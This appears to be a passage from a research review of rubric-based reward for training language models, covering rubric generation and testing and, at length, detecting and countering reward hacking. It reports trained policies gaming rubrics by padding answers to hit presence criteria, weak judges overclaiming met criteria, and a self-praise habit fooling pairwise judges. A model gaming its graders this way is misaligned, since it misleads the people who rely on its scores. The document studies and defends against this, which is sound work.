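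Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 500 others using physicians' rubrics. The model scored 0.0315 higher out of 1, or 4.5%, after training with Rubricon than with Recursive Rubric Decomposition. This implies final scores of about 0.73 and 0.70, up from 0.61 before training, so either set of rubrics was enough to get most of the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.021 to 0.043, but it reflects variation between prompts, not between training runs.

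Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard. *FinAutoRubric* reports that the expert rubrics in one financial benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. A rubric generator that lists more facts can therefore match the expert rubrics more closely without being more faithful to the task.

### Editing responses to meet a rubric

Two rubrics may rank existing responses similarly and still push a policy in different directions. Skalnes and colleagues tested for this by editing responses from GPT-5.6-Terra to 105 HealthBench questions. The model changed each response as little as possible so that it met every criterion in a generated rubric, and a judge then checked the new version against the expert rubric. The measure is

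transfer = net number of expert criteria gained / number of expert criteria failed before the edit

Suppose a response fails ten expert criteria. If the edited version meets three of those but fails one that the original met, the transfer is (3 − 1) / 10 = 20%.

Transfer was only 11% with rubrics from Claude Opus 5, and not clearly above zero with rubrics from two other models. When the researchers instead edited the responses to fail every generated criterion, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. These rubrics were therefore much better for detecting damage than for identifying what a good response still lacked.

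Part of the difference may come from the edits, because a response that breaks every criterion in a rubric is likely to be bad in many ways. The Rubricon results also show that training on generated rubrics can raise expert scores, at least for a weaker policy with more room to improve. A developer with a few dozen expert rubrics could repeat the test on responses from the policy it plans to train.

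### Rubrics on Trial

Yang and colleagues also test rubrics through responses, but their method, Rubrics on Trial, doesn't need expert rubrics. It starts with an empty rubric and repeatedly proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one into parts. Each proposed criterion has to pass two comparisons:

- A model writes a response that meets the current rubric and the new criterion, then edits it to violate only the new one.
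- The model writes the best response it can that violates the new criterion but meets the current rubric, then edits it to meet the new one.

The criterion enters the rubric only if a judge prefers the response that meets it both times.

The second comparison catches unnecessary criteria. Suppose a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires checking the options in at least two steps. In the first comparison, removing those steps may leave only the answer, so the criterion appears to improve the response. In the second, the model can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the judge declares a tie and the method rejects the criterion.

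Yang and colleagues support the approach with a proof about an idealized form of training. They assume that the trained policy always meets its rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Its responses then have the same distribution as the starting policy's responses that meet the rubric. Comparing the average quality of such responses for two rubrics would therefore show which rubric trains the better policy. In practice, a trained policy rarely meets every criterion, and one or two synthetic pairs give only a rough estimate of average quality.

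On nine sets of labelled pairs, the resulting rubrics averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative and 71.1% for rubrics written in one pass. Accuracy fell to 74.3% when the judge compared the text of the rubrics instead of the responses. Accuracy was 76.1% with only the first comparison and 77.3% with only the second, so using both improved it.

The benefit for training was less consistent. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.5 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 35.7 for the best alternative. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were nearly equal, at 44.0 and 43.9.

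The method also depends heavily on the judge. If the judge is biased toward longer responses, a criterion that calls for unnecessary detail could win both comparisons. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed the criteria, wrote the responses and compared them, so a developer should have people or a different model check some of its choices.

### Generators limited by the responses they saw

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenRubric* that generators trained on preferences inherit the coverage of the responses and labels in their training data. The generator gets no reward for including a requirement that all those responses meet, such as the use of Spanish in the cover-letter example. ReVeR's loss of explicit requirements is consistent with this argument.

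GenRubric instead learns from differences between rubrics for the same prompt. These differences can be substantial. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* compared three independently generated rubrics for each programming task. Scores for the same code had a standard deviation of 0.081 across rubrics, but only 0.020 across repeated judgments with the same rubric.

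For each unlabelled prompt, GenRubric samples eight rubrics. A fixed model writes a response guided by each one, then scores every response with every rubric. A rubric's main reward is the average score its response receives across all the rubrics, with each score taken as a share of the maximum under that rubric. For example, in a group of three rubrics, a narrow one might lead to a response that scores 1.0 on that rubric but 0.4 and 0.3 on the others, for a reward of 0.57. A broader one might lead to scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.80. Smaller terms penalize redundant criteria and reward rubrics that distinguish between the responses.

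On 700 questions about health, finance, law and research, this training raised the 8-billion-parameter GenRubric generator's rank correlation with expert rubrics from 0.324 to 0.452. GPT-5.2 reached 0.434, and five preference-trained generators reached between 0.18 and 0.27. The task was harder with only the three responses that the experts' rubric scored highest, but GenRubric still scored higher than GPT-5.2, at 0.209 compared with 0.171. In professional fields absent from its training data, GenRubric reached 0.210, compared with 0.122 for the original base model.

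The other generators' weakness may have causes other than preference labels. GenRubric was first trained to imitate about 207,000 example rubrics, and its rubrics are nearly seven times as long as those of Rubric-RM-8B. A fairer test would train one copy of the same generator on preferences and another with GenRubric's reward.

Agreement between rubrics also can't reveal a requirement that all of them miss. In the savings example, if all eight rubrics assumed an interest rate, a response that guessed the rate could score highly on every one. Chen and colleagues aren't limited by a particular set of labelled responses, but their generator still depends on what its own rubrics cover.

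### A checklist before training

1. **Split the data by prompt.** Keep all pairs from the same prompt together, either for building the rubric or for testing it. Otherwise, a criterion that fits one prompt can appear to work on new data.
2. **Swap the response order.** If a pairwise judge changes its choice when the responses swap places, count the pair as a tie. A consistent choice can still be wrong, as in the letter-counting example, so use a program for any criterion that one can check.
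3. **Test on responses from unseen models.** Include some from stronger models than those used to build the rubric, and check whether it still separates good responses from excellent ones.
4. **Compare with the judge using no rubric.** In *PReMISE*, a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the paper's own preference-selected rubric than with none. If the judge has a reference answer, keep it in both versions of the test. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that removing the criteria made no measurable difference when the judge still had the official answer.
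5. **Read a sample of the criteria beside their prompts.** List the requirements before reading the rubric, then look for missing requirements, unsupported assumptions and criteria that a good response could reasonably violate.

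## Detecting when a model exploits its rubric

A rubric can pass these tests and still fail during training, when the policy keeps writing new responses and learning from those that score highest. If a pattern in its responses earns points without helping the user, training reinforces it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The rubric score rises whether or not the responses get better, so the developer also needs a judgment that doesn't depend on the rubric, such as preferences from a blind judge.

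### Blind comparisons with the untrained model

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model with the untrained one on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

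The table counts the 432 prompts on which neither comparison ended in a tie:

| | Blind panel prefers untrained | Blind panel prefers trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel with rubric prefers untrained** | 51 | 8 |
| **Panel with rubric prefers trained** | 304 | 69 |

The panel reversed its preference for the trained model on 304 prompts (70%) when it couldn't see the rubric. The blind panel chose the untrained model almost as often when the trained one won under the rubric (82%) as when it didn't (86%), so the rubric result barely predicted the blind panel's choice.

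The blind panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require accuracy or forbid something had only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to its score. Its share of the accuracy and prohibition criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even a fall to zero would have lowered its score by only 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points, so the policy could gain far more by adding content than it could lose by making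 mistakes.

Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As they met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The additional errors may therefore be due to longer answers rather than a policy more prone to error.

The conflict was less common on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is on accuracy and things to avoid. On 33% of its prompts, the rubric favored the trained model while the blind panel favored the untrained one. This fits the explanation, although the prompts also differ.

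### Missing criteria and wrong verdicts

A rubric score can rise without a real improvement if the rubric leaves something out or the judge marks unmet criteria as met. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric requires a response to name who should avoid the drug, and the training judge marks this criterion as met when a response says only to ask a pharmacist. A stronger judge using the same rubric would probably catch the mistake. But if a response meets every criterion and also tells the user to take naproxen with ibuprofen, which is unsafe, both judges can correctly give it full marks, so detecting the problem requires a judge that looks beyond the rubric.

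A developer should check for wrong verdicts by having a different judge apply the same rubric, and for missing criteria by having a strong judge evaluate the responses without the rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of wrong verdicts. The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus a stronger judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the training judge marks eight as met. The stronger judge accepts four of those eight, plus one that the training judge rejected. The gap is 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5), while the overclaim fraction is 0.4. The gap is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

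Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score responses to the hard HealthBench prompts. Scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. Its growth matters more than its size, because a judge that is always stricter would produce a gap from the start.

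Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36.0%)
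- treating something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%)
- accepting a related point in place of the one required (29.4%)

The mix was nearly the same for both judges. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with the first group, whichever judge a developer uses.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric included, and the developer compares the probabilities the policy gives them with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it could read the rubric. In all four training runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. But the method takes the rubric as the goal, so it can't detect missing criteria.

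### What each remedy changed

Researchers have tested several remedies, but with different policies and measures, so the sizes of the effects below aren't comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | Change in blind rating of overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Grouping criteria | Score on physicians' criteria not used in training | 26.0 | 36.8 |
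| Removing about half the criteria at random | Stronger judge's score, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Removing about half the criteria at random | Stronger judge's score, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Repairing rubrics before training | Accuracy on preference pairs | 70.1% | 77.1% |

A stronger judge cut the quality loss in medicine by more than half, but the policy still ended up worse than it started. The other remedies change the rubric or how its criteria count towards the reward.

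### When easy criteria outweigh a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces part of the problem to adding up separate criteria. The table below simplifies one of the paper's rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get urgent medical care | 10 | yes | no |
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | yes | yes |
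| States that the pain followed the accident | 8 | yes | yes |
| Explains which tests a doctor may order | 9 | no | yes |
| Describes whiplash as a common injury | 7 | no | yes |
| **Score when added up** | | **0.64** | **0.77** |
| **Score when grouped** | | **0.64** | **0.36** |

Response B never tells a possibly injured person to get help, but it gains more points for tests and whiplash than it loses for that omission, so GRPO would push the policy towards B. The grouped score gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. The groups here are the first three criteria and the last two, so A scores 28 of 44 points and B scores 16.

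The paper's method, ProRubric, has a language model sort a rubric into two to five such groups. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. But points from different groups are still added together. In the full rubric for this prompt, recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of 233 points, so a response that fails only that group scores 0.75. A developer could cap the whole score when a response fails an essential requirement.

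The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual prompts. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
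| Added up, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria and reducing the weight of trivial ones didn't help. The lower length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Using one rating for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric and requires no rewriting, so it is sensible to try first. It also worked better for Gunjal and colleagues. Even the best version recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness.

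Before training, a developer can test whether a rubric is exploitable by editing existing responses and scoring them again. In 300 clinical cases, mentioning a rubric item without explaining it raised the summed score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With ProRubric, the mention raised the score by 2.2 points, and the deletion lowered it by the same amount.

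### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward only on some steps.

Suppose one response leads the group average by 6 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses keep an average lead of 3 points. But the lead varies much more when it depends on one criterion:

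one criterion: standard deviation = √(0.25 × 6²) = 3

six criteria: standard deviation = √(6 × 0.25 × 1²) = 1.2

Broad improvements therefore give the policy a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it explains the gains.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were 69.8 and 67.5, both well above the 57.4 that the dropout policy averaged late in training. Scoring saved versions of the policy with a stronger judge and keeping the best one would have helped more than dropout alone.

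The gains in medicine may also be partly due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with dropout. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, while the policy without dropout scored 23.2.

Repeated criteria weaken the method, because a copy can keep rewarding a trick after the original is removed. At a 50% removal rate, three criteria that state the same requirement are all removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in all but one pair of runs, where the score was 1.1 points lower. The largest gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy.

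### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. Adding criteria online can, but the extractor first has to see the problem in the policy's responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before training. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. A model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious flaw, and describes the flaw.
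2. If the response gets full marks, a blind judge decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The revision stays only if the flawed response now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

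The most accurate alternative reached 74.0% on the preference pairs, about 3 points below RubricArmor. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing a response, so much of the benefit comes from testing the rubric on an actual answer. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, with the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

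Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some leads were tiny. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 42.4 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 using the next-best method. The researchers didn't track blind preferences or the proxy–gold gap during training, so these results are only indirect evidence that the policies exploited their rubrics less. The same model also wrote the flawed responses, judged them and repaired the rubrics, so the repaired rubrics won't cover flaws it doesn't recognize.

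### When blind judges disagree

Blind judges have their own biases, so their disagreement with a rubric doesn't prove the rubric wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues told their blind panel to mark down padding and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than the share of false claims. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they make a long response more likely to lose.

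During training, the blind panel's rating for factual correctness fell, but when the same models graded with the rubrics, the share of accuracy criteria that the policy met rose from 36.2% to 39.1%.

Changing the blind judge can reverse which model wins a comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 pairs of responses to compare an untrained model with one trained on summed science-rubric scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in 262 pairs and the untrained one in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model in 15 and the untrained one in 151. In the remaining pairs, the judge either declared a tie or changed its choice when the responses appeared in the opposite order.

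DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding when it checked separately whether responses avoided repetition and unnecessary material. It passed at most 1% of the trained-model responses it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's responses. Its preferences apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna's didn't. The right balance depends partly on what users want, so a third model can't settle the disagreement.

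Blind judges can also share the weakness that the policy exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for responses that praised themselves. It scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 when trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of responses, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without. A developer who relied on that comparison would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairwise judge may reward the same habits. Human judges can be biased too, and the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer responses.

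To find out which signal is wrong, the developer can start with the prompts where the rubric favors the trained model and the blind judge favors the untrained one. Regenerating both responses under the same length limit shows whether the blind judge still prefers the untrained model. Experts can then check a sample for specific points, such as whether a claim is false or whether the extra material would help the user. If they find errors that no criterion covers, the rubric needs a new criterion. If a response earned credit for something it doesn't contain, the training judge needs replacing or the criterion needs clearer wording. If the experts find the added detail accurate and useful, the blind judge's bias against long responses is the more likely problem.
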